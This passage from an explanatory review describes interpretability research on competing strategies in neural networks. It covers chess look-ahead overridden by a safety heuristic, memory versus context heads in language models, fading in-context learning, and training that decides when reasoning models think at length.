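They replaced the activations at one square with activations from a slightly altered position in which the right move no longer works. In layer 10, doing this at the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The same change at the most sensitive square with no special role in the puzzle lowered them by only 0.55. They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square back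 to the first move's. Zeroing that one connection usually did more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe identified the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, while the signal for the seventh was faint. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two lines of about equal strength. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it compares lines. Jenner and colleagues had not tested this.

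Cruz acknowledges that this could be sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning. A network that had memorised many patterns spanning several moves would also need information about future squares. In that case, the conflict described below would be between two kinds of heuristic, one of which takes specific future moves into account.

### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that the network solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They used the logit lens to read a move preference from every layer. To read layer 12, for example, they let the network run normally up to that point, zeroed everything that later layers would add, and passed the result through the usual output stage. This gives the move the network would choose if it stopped there.

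Such readings could be meaningless, because training never required the output stage to decode the middle layers directly. Sandmann and colleagues therefore had the layers play chess against each other. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, and the Elo rating was 609 for layer 0, 1,082 for layer 10, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The readings thus contain information about chess, although a low rating might partly reflect a poor fit between the layer and the output stage.

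In one of their positions, capturing on f1 with the queen forces checkmate in two, and every other move loses. The table compares the network's probabilities for this capture and for the move it finally ranks first, a queen retreat to c8.

| Reading | Capture on f1 (per cent) | Retreat to c8 (per cent) | Capture's margin in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 60.3 | 0.06 | 6.9 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 0.07 | 7.1 |
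| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Final output | 5.8 | 37.0 | −1.9 |

The last two layers moved the margin by 9 log-odds against the winning move.

Sandmann and colleagues call a position a forgotten puzzle if the right first move is the network's top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. Using filters like those of the 2024 study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played, so it can finish these combinations if someone plays the first move.

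The filters select difficult puzzles, so forgetting is rarer than these numbers suggest. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6 per cent. The study's other figures for this set imply that about 450 puzzles were forgotten, or roughly two-fifths of the failures.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

An earlier layer might also rank the right move first by luck. In the example, the capture already ranked first at layer 0, and the early layers tend to rank captures of any kind highly. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles.

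Look-ahead was usually present. In 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test, disrupting the third move's square had a larger effect than 95 per cent of disruptions at random squares. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In the example, cutting the single connection in layer 12 reduced the capture's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent, so the capture's remaining support depended on look-ahead.

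It is harder to show that look-ahead put the right move on top in the first place. The researchers tested this on 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move was still on top at layer 13. Cutting the connection removed the move from the top in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the head's other connections. Cutting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 per cent, against 7.5 per cent for a comparable control. These are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. So in a large minority of these puzzles, the network discarded an answer that depended on look-ahead. In others, a simple bias towards captures and checks may have been enough to find the move.

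The network also estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it estimates a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move it chose. This comparison requires running the network again on each new position, so it doesn't show that the network had already judged the right move to be better when it chose another. In the original position, its estimated chance of winning averages 21.6 per cent for forgotten puzzles and 63.0 per cent for solved ones. After the right move, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6 per cent.

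In the pass that chooses the move, the network represents the right move and part of its continuation, but its value estimate does not indicate a win. The override may cause this low estimate, because the value estimate is roughly an average over the moves the network would play. Averaging the values of the positions after each move, weighted by the move's probability, gives a 23.0 per cent chance of winning, close to the direct estimate. The right move contributes more than half of that figure, although the network plays it with an average probability of only 16.9 per cent.

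### Where the right move loses

The network still solves 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles after the attention step of the last layer. By definition, it solves none of them after the feed-forward step that follows, so most are lost in that feed-forward step.

The last layer's attention step restores the right move to the top in many more forgotten puzzles than it displaces it. The right move is on top in only 43.7 per cent of these puzzles at layer 13, but in 63.4 per cent after the attention step. In the remaining 36.6 per cent, it has already lost its lead before the final feed-forward step, so an engineer could not fix every case by changing that step alone.

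The rejected moves have a lot in common. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the solver falls behind in material at some point, and 76.9 per cent of the right first moves give check. In 68.3 per cent of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play, and measured it with terms from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, that score things like the safety of each king. For a given layer, they calculated

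expected change in safety = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in safety it causes)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's own king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 80 per cent and the quiet move 20 per cent, the expected change in king safety is −30 points. If the probabilities are reversed, it is 0. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats.

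They then tested whether this preference causes the forgetting. From ordinary games, they calculated the direction in the activations that most increases the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. They then shifted the activations after layer 13 in the opposite direction, by half the activations' average size. On the broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the network gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also recovered the solutions to 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the setting. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

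This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but 71.7 per cent may overstate its share. With the same intervention, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the broader set that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are usually aggressive (in the forgotten set, 98.3 per cent start with a capture, a check or a sacrifice), so making the network more aggressive helps even when there was no earlier correct answer to override.

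Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety measures just identified such moves. Measures that identified them more closely tended to recover more puzzles, but three of the four safety measures recovered more than this relationship predicted. A push towards aggression as early as layer 2 also recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. Middle-layer readings barely changed, and about three-quarters of the gain for the right move appeared in the final layer. This fits a weaker override better than a stronger look-ahead.

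*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) describes a similar failure in BT4, a newer Leela network. In a position with checkmate available in one move, BT4 gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues broke the network's activations into features and removed one that registers the player's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. The probability of the mating move rose to 90.6 per cent. They attribute the network's preference for the capture to too much weight on defence. This is only one position, but the result comes from a different network and method.

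### Summing or gating?

The override looks like summed control, as in the worked example where a confident heuristic outweighs the planner. Evidence from BT4 gives this interpretation some further support. Lin and colleagues identified the 100 features that mattered most for each of the network's top two moves in a position. The average overlap implies that the two sets share only about 13 features, so the network seems to compute most of the support for each move separately before comparing them at the output.

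However, this separates moves but not strategies, because look-ahead and a safety heuristic could both contribute to the features behind a single move. Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the network implements the preference for safety, so the last layer could also contain something closer to a gate, such as units that suppress sacrifices only in certain positions. Their intervention would probably work with or without such a mechanism.

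### A prior that is usually right

The final layer causes these failures, but the network plays better with it overall. If the network stopped at layer 13, it would recover 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles but fail on 23.3 per cent of the solved ones, or about 5,500, for a net loss of roughly 1,700. The difference is larger in ordinary games. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1,670 can expect to score about 3 per cent against one rated 2,268.

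The preference for safety helps make the network strong, because most sacrifices in ordinary games are mistakes. The last few layers also perform much of the look-ahead, including moving information between future squares. Ablating these layers would therefore damage the planner and the heuristics together, unlike the paired lesions in rats.

The training objective also favours the right move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the network's training targets on every forgotten puzzle, the targets put an average of 93.1 per cent on the right move. Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution, but they probably never appeared in training. The network seems to have learned a rule that works across its training games and applied it to rare positions where that rule fails.

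This is a problem for the steering argument, which requires the planner to determine the output at the decisive moves. In a mate-in-two puzzle, a single move can decide the game, and the heuristics can override look-ahead because the right move looks dangerous. If the quiet move played instead lets the opponent escape or win, look-ahead cannot correct the choice later. Someone who found the look-ahead mechanism and assumed it controlled the output would predict the wrong move in thousands of these positions.

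A network that plays a wrong move may still be able to find the right one. In the chess network, one fixed change to the activations recovered most of the solutions it had missed. If a network's heuristics suppress a planner with harmful aims, a small change to the network or its inputs might let that planner control its behaviour. The chess results do not show that this happens with harmful aims.

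### Would a reliability gate have helped?

The arbiter proposed for the human brain relies on recent prediction errors. The chess network keeps no running record of its errors, and its weights are fixed, so a gate inside the network would have to use average reliability learned in training or some cue in the current position.

Layer 13 is an imperfect stand-in for the network before the final override. In about 9,280 puzzles across the forgotten and solved sets, either layer 13 or the final output ranks the right move first, but not both. The final output is right in 59 per cent of them. A gate that always used whichever was more reliable on average would therefore use the final output and leave every forgotten puzzle unsolved.

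Using confidence to control the gate would not help much either. Layer 13 gives the right move a median probability of 0.26 in forgotten puzzles and 0.47 in solved ones, so a gate that gave more weight to look-ahead when its confidence was high would tend to give it less weight in the forgotten puzzles, where protecting it matters most.

A more specific cue might work, such as a gate that reduces the weight on safety when a sacrifice leaves the opponent only one reasonable reply. Gradient descent could in principle learn such a rule, but it would need enough examples where safe play is wrong. A gate trained on the same games as the rest of the network would face the same shortage of those examples.

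The full engine solves the problem by checking consequences. Its search repeatedly selects the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result found so far after the move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a factor that grows slowly. As n rises, the results count for more relative to the network's initial preference.

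In the example position, the network's value estimate is close to 1 after the capture on f1 and about −0.99 after the retreat to c8. Suppose the search has tried the retreat four times and the capture once. With c at 1.745, its starting value in the engine, the capture scores about 1.11 and the retreat about −0.70, so the search now concentrates on the capture, even though the network initially gave the retreat six times the probability.

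The engine finds the right first move in 53.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles when each search is limited to 8 positions, 92.0 per cent with 128 positions and 99.1 per cent with 2,048. When Sandmann and colleagues used layer 13's move preferences to guide the search instead, it found the right move in 75.3 per cent with 8 positions. The override therefore makes the deployed engine's search less efficient but rarely changes its final move when the engine can search many positions. This correction comes from a search that engineers wrote, and a network that acts on its first answer doesn't have it.

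## Language models choosing between memory and context

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital. A language model can answer "Warsaw", which it learned in training, or "London", which it can copy from the prompt. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

Choosing between memory and context is a form of arbitration between two sources of information. These experiments test whether end-to-end training puts competing processes in separate parts of a network, and they are easier to interpret than the chess results because researchers know in advance which answer comes from which source. They can't show how a planner and a habit would share control, because neither recalling a fact nor copying a word involves predicting the consequences of an action.

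### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested models on 62,992 prompts that gave the wrong capital for a country, such as London for Poland. They calculated how much each attention head's output directly favoured the memorised answer, "Warsaw", over the prompt's answer, "London". They called heads that favoured the memorised answer memory heads and those that favoured the prompt's answer in-context heads.

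Pythia-1.4b, a model with 1.4 billion weights, normally gave the prompt's city 26 per cent of the time and the memorised one 43 per cent. Multiplying the output of a single memory head by −0.7 changed these figures to 86 and 4 per cent. The negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it, so the head suppresses the memorised answer it would otherwise promote. Amplifying the head raised memorised answers only to 50 per cent. The same negative setting failed on a broader set of facts, where both kinds of answer became rarer. The head mostly promotes geographical words, so it may contribute knowledge of places rather than control the use of memory in general.

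In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) found memory heads and context heads in the later layers and suggested that the two might be mutually exclusive during a conflict. Across eight models, removing heads that worked against the memorised answer raised that answer's average share from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent. Removing heads that worked against the prompt's answer raised its share from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. The researchers called the heads universal because those selected on capitals also worked for other relations, such as a country's official language. These paired results look like the double dissociation in rats, although the researchers warned that the heads might have other functions.

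### Heads that change role

In both studies, the false claim was usually a single sentence. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, also presented it in a coherent passage with persuasive supporting detail. Gemma-2b, a small Google model, named the correct capital 94 per cent of the time without a conflict, 15 per cent after a single false sentence and 1 per cent after such a passage.

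The table covers the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer after a single sentence. For each head, it gives the percentage-point change in each answer's probability when the researchers removed that head.

| Head (layer, number) | Prompt's answer, after a sentence | Prompt's answer, after a passage | Memorised answer, after a sentence | Memorised answer, after a passage |
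|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

Li and colleagues call these the top context heads, although a head whose removal favours the prompt would be a memory head under Jin and colleagues' definition. Two of the four reversed their role when the conflict came in a passage.

Whole attention and feed-forward blocks also had inconsistent effects. Removing almost any of them made the memorised answer less likely when there was no conflict and more likely after a misleading passage. Only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block had an effect in the same direction in all three conditions, and all seven favoured the memorised answer.

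The effects of removing several heads were also not additive. Li and colleagues ranked heads whose individual removal made the memorised answer more likely, then removed several at once from a model given a misleading passage. The probability of the memorised answer rose from 0.03 to 0.12 without the top head and to 0.24 without the top three, but only to 0.14 without the top ten. The probability fell after the later removals instead of levelling off, so some removals that raised it on their own lowered it in combination.

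### Why ablations can mislead

Li and colleagues explain these results with a two-layer transformer that has one attention head in each layer. The head in layer 1 marks each word with information about the word before it. The head in layer 2 can use these marks to find what followed a phrase earlier in the prompt and copy it. The same layer-2 head can also attend to "Poland" and produce the capital it has memorised. The support for each answer is proportional to

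prompt's answer: e^C₁ × C₃

memorised answer: e^C₂ × C₄

where C₁ and C₂ determine how much attention the head pays to each source, and C₃ and C₄ determine how strongly it writes each answer.

With made-up values of 3 for C₁, 2 for C₂, 1 for C₃ and 2 for C₄, the prompt's answer wins by 20.1 to 14.8. Without the layer-1 head, the layer-2 head can no longer find the word to copy, so C₁ is effectively 0 and the memorised answer wins by 14.8 to 1. Both heads look like context heads in the intact network, but removing both to restore the memorised answer would remove the memory as well. Li and colleagues also show that gradient descent can produce a shared head like the one in layer 2, under simplifying assumptions that include a working layer 1.

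Ablating a part shows what it does only if it does the same thing in other situations and when other parts are missing. If its role depends on its input from earlier layers, two ablations might produce a double dissociation on one kind of prompt and the reverse pattern on another. Planning channels in the Sokoban network are easier to isolate, but researchers have tested them on only one kind of task.

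Because parts are shared, it is also risky to assume that disabling a set of heads will always have the same effect. Disabling heads 9,3 and 13,5 in Gemma-2b would make the model follow its documents more when they are single sentences but less when they are coherent passages.

Li and colleagues controlled the choice between memory and context more reliably. They selected attention heads that had a consistent effect across all types of conflict, recorded their outputs in an unaltered run, and added scaled copies of those outputs in a second run. This raised Gemma-2b's average accuracy after misleading passages from 0.2 to 73.4 per cent across six kinds of fact. A version that used only one run reached 52.7 per cent. Some heads therefore do have stable effects, but finding them required tests on several kinds of conflict.

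In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) found more consistency in a related task. Their prompts contained a true but irrelevant fact, such as the capital of Japan before a question about the capital of China. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for sets of 80 heads whose removal made the model less likely to repeat the irrelevant answer. A set found using all 19 types of fact shared an average of 33 heads with the sets found for single types, compared with about six expected by chance. Removing this set left ordinary recall of facts largely intact.

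When Zheng and Shi removed groups of heads in different combinations, the effects were roughly additive. Adding the groups' separate effects explained 57 per cent of the variation, and allowing for interactions barely improved the fit. This is compatible with the result in Gemma-2b, because nothing in these prompts was false and the search chose heads for their combined effect. It suggests that networks can have reusable parts for following context, even if some of those parts also do other work.

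### Looking for a switch

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) provides the best evidence for something like a switch. It reports that a single direction in one layer encodes whether a model follows the prompt or its prior knowledge. The researchers found this direction in a model trained to follow whichever one it was told to, and adjusting it also controlled the choice in versions of the model without that training.

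However, a direction that researchers can use to control a model may not be one that the model normally uses. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by varying the authority of a false claim. For example, a prompt might say that grass was definitely purple or that this was an unverified rumour. They identified a direction for authority from prompts with true claims. They then swapped the activations along this direction, at eight layers, between pairs of prompts that made the same false claim with high and low authority.

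The swaps closed 68 per cent of the difference in behaviour in Qwen, 56 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in OLMo, while random swaps had almost no effect. These figures add the effects of raising and lowering authority, so a signal that fully explained the difference would score 200 per cent. The authority signal influences the choice, but other things evidently do too.

The direction was also specific to the task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from materials questions closed 57 per cent of the gap, while one learned from colour questions closed only 9 per cent. Yet activation values from colour prompts closed 68 per cent when Shih and colleagues inserted them along the materials direction. The model may therefore represent authority in a similar way in both tasks but along different directions, so a monitor trained on one task could miss the same signal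 in another.

Some models also seem to gate recall. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied models that process both text and images. When the text names a person or building, attention to a conflicting claim suppresses the feed-forward layers that would otherwise recall the fact. Blocking this attention made the memorised answer more likely, but most of that change disappeared when they held those layers at the outputs they had before the blocking. So the attention acts mainly by suppressing recall, which is closer to gating than to adding up the support for each answer.

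The gate depends on how early the model identifies the building. Identification takes more layers when the building is shown in a picture, so the suppression comes too late. Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised country for 2 per cent of buildings named in text and 83 per cent of those shown in pictures. When Paraselli and colleagues fed image activations from later layers back into the first layer, memorised answers fell towards the rate for text. The difference between text and pictures varied a lot by model and question, and was small in Gemma-3-27B. A gate can therefore work for one kind of input and fail for another, even when the conflict is the same.

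### What predicts which source wins

Yu and colleagues found that models relied more on memory when they were larger and when the question was about a country that appeared often in their training data. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models and extended it to six kinds of fact. Larger models again tended to give more memorised answers, but the frequency of a country's name had a clear effect in only 17 models and no effect in Qwen3-32B, the largest.

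Other influences were less consistent. Further training after the initial phase reduced memorised answers by 13 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 family but increased them by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. Rewording the question could shift the rate by up to 95 points. A coherent passage supporting the false claim made the prompt's answer more likely in every model. In one Pythia model, 128 tokens about plant cells also raised the share of answers taken from the prompt, from 29 to 93 per cent, but the same text often lowered it in other families. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that arbitration between memory and context is "not a stable, model-level property".

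*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models with questions mostly about films, books and other creative works, and found that instructions had the largest effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a contradicting statement 99 per cent of the time when it had not yet answered the question. If it had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, it followed the statement 95 per cent of the time on obscure subjects and 72 per cent on popular ones.

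In a separate test, Claude always gave the document's answer when instructed to use only the document. It did so 8 per cent of the time when instructed to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. DeepSeek V3 still gave the document's answer 71 per cent of the time under the second instruction. A prompt can therefore change how much a model relies on memory or context without the record of past reliability that the proposed human arbiter needs.

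### In-context learning that emerges and fades

The balance between memory and context can also change during training. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt without changing the network's weights. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer in which this ability appeared and later disappeared (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*).

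The transformer had two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character for the network to label. One of the labelled characters always belonged to the same class as the third, so the network could find the match and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Each of the 12,800 classes also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead.

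The network ended up with a mixed strategy that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. It stored each character's label in its weights but relied on that label also appearing somewhere in the prompt. To test which strategy was in control, they swapped the two labels in the prompt. Suppose character X had label 24 in training but appears next to 25 in the test. In-context learning gives 25, while the mixed strategy gives 24. The network mostly gave the label shown next to the character early in training and the label stored in its weights by the end. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

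The researchers combined layers from different stages of training to locate the change. Putting the finished network's second layer into earlier versions hardly changed their behaviour, except in versions from the very start of training. When the first layer was fixed at an earlier stage, the network kept using its strategy from that stage. The change therefore happened in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The second layer copied labels to the output under both strategies.

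Ablations of the finished network show that constrained recall depends heavily on the first layer. Removing the first layer's influence on where the second layer's heads attend cut accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, and removing its influence on what those heads copy cut it to 59.3 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Removing the first layer's direct contribution to the output had almost no effect.

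Damage to the first layer would therefore disrupt in-context learning early in training and constrained recall later, while damage to the second would disrupt whichever strategy the network was using. No pair of lesions to whole layers would separate the two strategies.

Sharing the second layer also helped in-context learning emerge. When labels changed from one prompt to the next, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network struggled to learn. It learned quickly when given the finished network's second layer. A second layer from a network trained only on constrained recall also helped, but only if the researchers took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. But once constrained recall had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear even when the researchers switched to training data that allowed both. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation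 and competition "coopetition".

Their mathematical model of this process has the form

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × C

E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ is the error of constrained recall. Each depends on parts shared by both strategies and on a part specific to its own strategy. C is large when both specific parts are active, and α sets how strongly they compete. The part specific to constrained recall is larger, so it takes longer to learn.

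If μ is 0.1 and both errors start at 1, the loss is 1.1, ignoring competition. Perfect in-context learning reduces it to 0.1, and only improving constrained recall can remove the rest. As constrained recall improves, competition shrinks the part specific to in-context learning. If μ were 0, either strategy could bring the loss to zero, and in-context learning would remain because it develops faster.

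The researchers tested this prediction by making in-context learning easier. Instead of different drawings of the matching characters, they used the same drawing in both places. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward blocks, where, without this change, it had only partly faded by the end of training.

### When the fading does not occur

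Fading also depends on the variety of the training data. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that it was typical when training included a moderate variety of tasks. Networks memorised immediately when there was little variety, and often continued to generalise throughout training when there was a lot. Memorising can take over only if the model can store what it needs to, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes training data with about 410 million different sets of labelling rules, far too many for its model to store.

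In-context learning may sometimes fade without any competition between two strategies. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that a network can be learning a memorising solution from the start. Its first, rough approximation to that solution happens to generalise to new tasks, and this ability fades as the fit becomes more exact. Performance on new tasks would then rise and fall just as it does when one strategy replaces another, even though the network never switches. The layer swaps are good evidence that the mechanism changed in Singh and colleagues' network, but other cases of fading need similar tests.

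The network somewhat resembles overtrained rats, since long practice replaces a flexible response with a stored one in both. Variety in training may also help both stay flexible, since rats trained with two actions and two foods keep planning for longer. But neither of the network's strategies predicts the consequences of an action, so the network is not shifting from planning to habit. Longer training also does not always make a network rely more on stored answers, since the outcome depends on which strategy works better on the training data.

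The earlier ability may also be harder to recover in a network than in a brain. Habitual mice became goal-directed again when researchers silenced the infralimbic cortex. In the transformer, the first-layer heads needed for in-context learning had taken on another role, so disabling constrained recall at the end of training would probably not restore in-context learning.

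## Reasoning models that decide when to think at length

The networks described so far have to settle any competition between strategies inside their layers, but a commercial AI system can also settle it outside them. Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and someone or something has to decide which requests get one. If a separate part of the system decides, the system has an arbiter and is not monolithic.

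A model that thinks at length may try several approaches, check its steps and backtrack. This looks like search, but it isn't necessarily planning, because a long derivation need not predict the consequences of any action. A direct answer isn't always a habit either, since the chess network looks ahead in a single pass. Still, the choice between long thinking and a direct answer raises the question of when extra computation is worthwhile, as the choice between planning and habit does.

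### Routers, budgets and models that choose

GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a separate router. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. It based the choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. This is gated control with a weight that is always 0 or 1. In Sripada's terms, the router selects a system first and runs only that one.

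OpenAI already planned to merge the two models into one, and it withdrew the router in stages. By November 2025, the fast model, then GPT-5.1 Instant, could decide for itself when to reason, although an "Auto" setting still routed requests between models (OpenAI, quoted in Willison, 2025). In December, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for users on its free and cheapest paid plans (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). In June 2026, Instant could still pass complex requests to the reasoning model on OpenAI's other plans. On 14 September, OpenAI ended this automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers too.

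ChatGPT now leaves most of the choice of how long to think to the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, lists thinking levels from Instant to Extra High, plus a Pro option, with availability depending on the plan. According to OpenAI, in October asking for harder thinking in the prompt did not move a Plus or Pro user to a higher level. Business customers have a setting that lets Instant think for longer on its own, and ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety reasons. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 at the Medium level instead, so the amount of thinking can depend on a quota as well as on the question.

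Programmers who build on the models also set the level of reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they can change it during a conversation but cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Anthropic gives more of the choice to the model. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude evaluates each request and decides whether to think and for how long. Users choose one of five effort levels, which guide this decision but don't dictate it. At the default level, Claude almost always thinks, and at the lowest it skips thinking on simple tasks. Users can limit the total length of the output but not the thinking alone. Earlier models accepted a thinking budget in tokens. Anthropic marked it for removal with Claude Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 rejects it, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

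Google made a similar change starting with Gemini 3, replacing token budgets with thinking levels. Gemini 3 models adjust how much they think by default. According to Google, Gemini 2.5 and earlier models control their own thinking up to 8,192 tokens when no budget is set.

A separate router was thus a real arbiter in a widely used product, but by late 2026 one model usually does both the quick and the slow work, at a thinking level set by a person or a program. "Monolithic" describes these models better than it described ChatGPT in 2025, but because the level is set from outside, the choice is not entirely the network's own.

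### Rewarding a model for not thinking

Developers' manuals explain how to use these controls but not how training teaches a model to decide when to think at length. Two research methods from 2025 show how such training can be done.

In Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, the choice depends on one token. The model normally writes its thoughts in a special segment and then a solution. If its first token is the marker that closes the segment, it has skipped thinking. During training, each response to a mathematics problem earns

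correctness (1 or 0) + δ if the model skipped thinking − the original model's average score on that problem

The last term is the same for both modes, so it doesn't affect which one gets the higher reward. The bonus δ is the accuracy the researchers were willing to give up to have the model skip thinking. If δ is 0.05 and the model solves a problem 95 per cent of the time with thinking and 92 per cent without, skipping gets the higher reward, because 0.92 + 0.05 is more than 0.95. If the figures are 90 and 60 per cent, thinking gets the higher reward.

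Training by reward can improve the choice between two strategies only if the model produces both during training. The original model always thought before answering, so Zhang and colleagues forced half of the training responses to skip thinking. Without this step, average response length on a set of competition problems fell only to about 3,500 tokens before rising again, compared with under 2,000 tokens with it.

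The table gives results for a model with 7 billion weights. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, followed by average length in tokens.

| Test | Always thinks | Never thinks | AdaptThink | Problems on which AdaptThink skips thinking (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9; 682 | 85.1; 283 | 91.0; 309 | 99.6 |
| MATH500 (school competitions) | 90.2; 3,674 | 80.6; 697 | 92.0; 1,875 | 76.6 |
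| AIME 2024 (olympiad level) | 53.5; 10,306 | 24.2; 1,929 | 55.6; 8,599 | 6.3 |

Across the three tests, accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average and length fell by 40 per cent. The extra training probably accounts for some of the gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also used the same problems to train a model with a method that penalises length but never skips thinking. That method raised accuracy by 1.0 point and reduced length by only 9 per cent.

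Raising the bonus δ from 0 to 0.1 made a smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, answer 83.5 per cent of AIME problems without thinking, up from 0.2 per cent. Its accuracy on that test fell from 34.8 to 26.7 per cent.

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trains a model to begin each response with one of two special tokens, one for a short answer and one for a long chain of thought. The model first learns to imitate a concise model after the short-answer token and a reasoning model after the other. Reinforcement learning then teaches it which token to choose. The reward is 1 for a correct short answer, 1 − γ for a correct long answer, and −1 for a wrong answer in either mode.

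If p is the chance of success with a short answer and q the chance with a long one, the short answer has the higher expected reward when

p > q × (1 − γ/2)

If γ is 0.1 and thinking succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a short answer is preferable only if it succeeds more than 85.5 per cent of the time. When a problem is so hard that thinking succeeds 2 per cent of the time and a short answer never does, Thinkless still favours thinking, because a failed long answer is penalised no more than a failed short one. AdaptThink with δ at 0.05 favours skipping the thinking, because a certain bonus of 0.05 is worth more than a 2 per cent chance of a reward of 1.

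This may be one reason the two methods treat hard problems differently. Both teams trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on AIME the Thinkless version always thought, while the AdaptThink version, with δ set to 0.05, skipped thinking 40 per cent of the time.

Fang and colleagues also had to keep long responses from weakening the training signal for the first token, which selects either thinking or a short answer. Standard training averages over all the tokens in a response, so the first token would count for about 1/500 of a 500-token answer and 1/10,000 of a 10,000-token one. Training would then adjust the probability of the thinking token about 20 times more slowly than that of the short-answer token. Early in training, this imbalance can make the model settle on a single mode. Fang and colleagues gave the first token a fixed weight of 1/1000, whatever the length of the response.

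On GSM8K, the Thinkless model used its thinking mode for 13 per cent of problems. Its responses were on average 67 per cent shorter than the original reasoning model's, and its accuracy was 0.7 points higher. On MATH500, it used thinking mode for 52 per cent of problems, and its responses were 55 per cent shorter, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower. On AIME, it used thinking mode for every problem, yet its responses were still 61 per cent shorter, with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of the saving on AIME must therefore come from shorter chains of thought rather than from choosing when to think.

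### Who pays for the thinking

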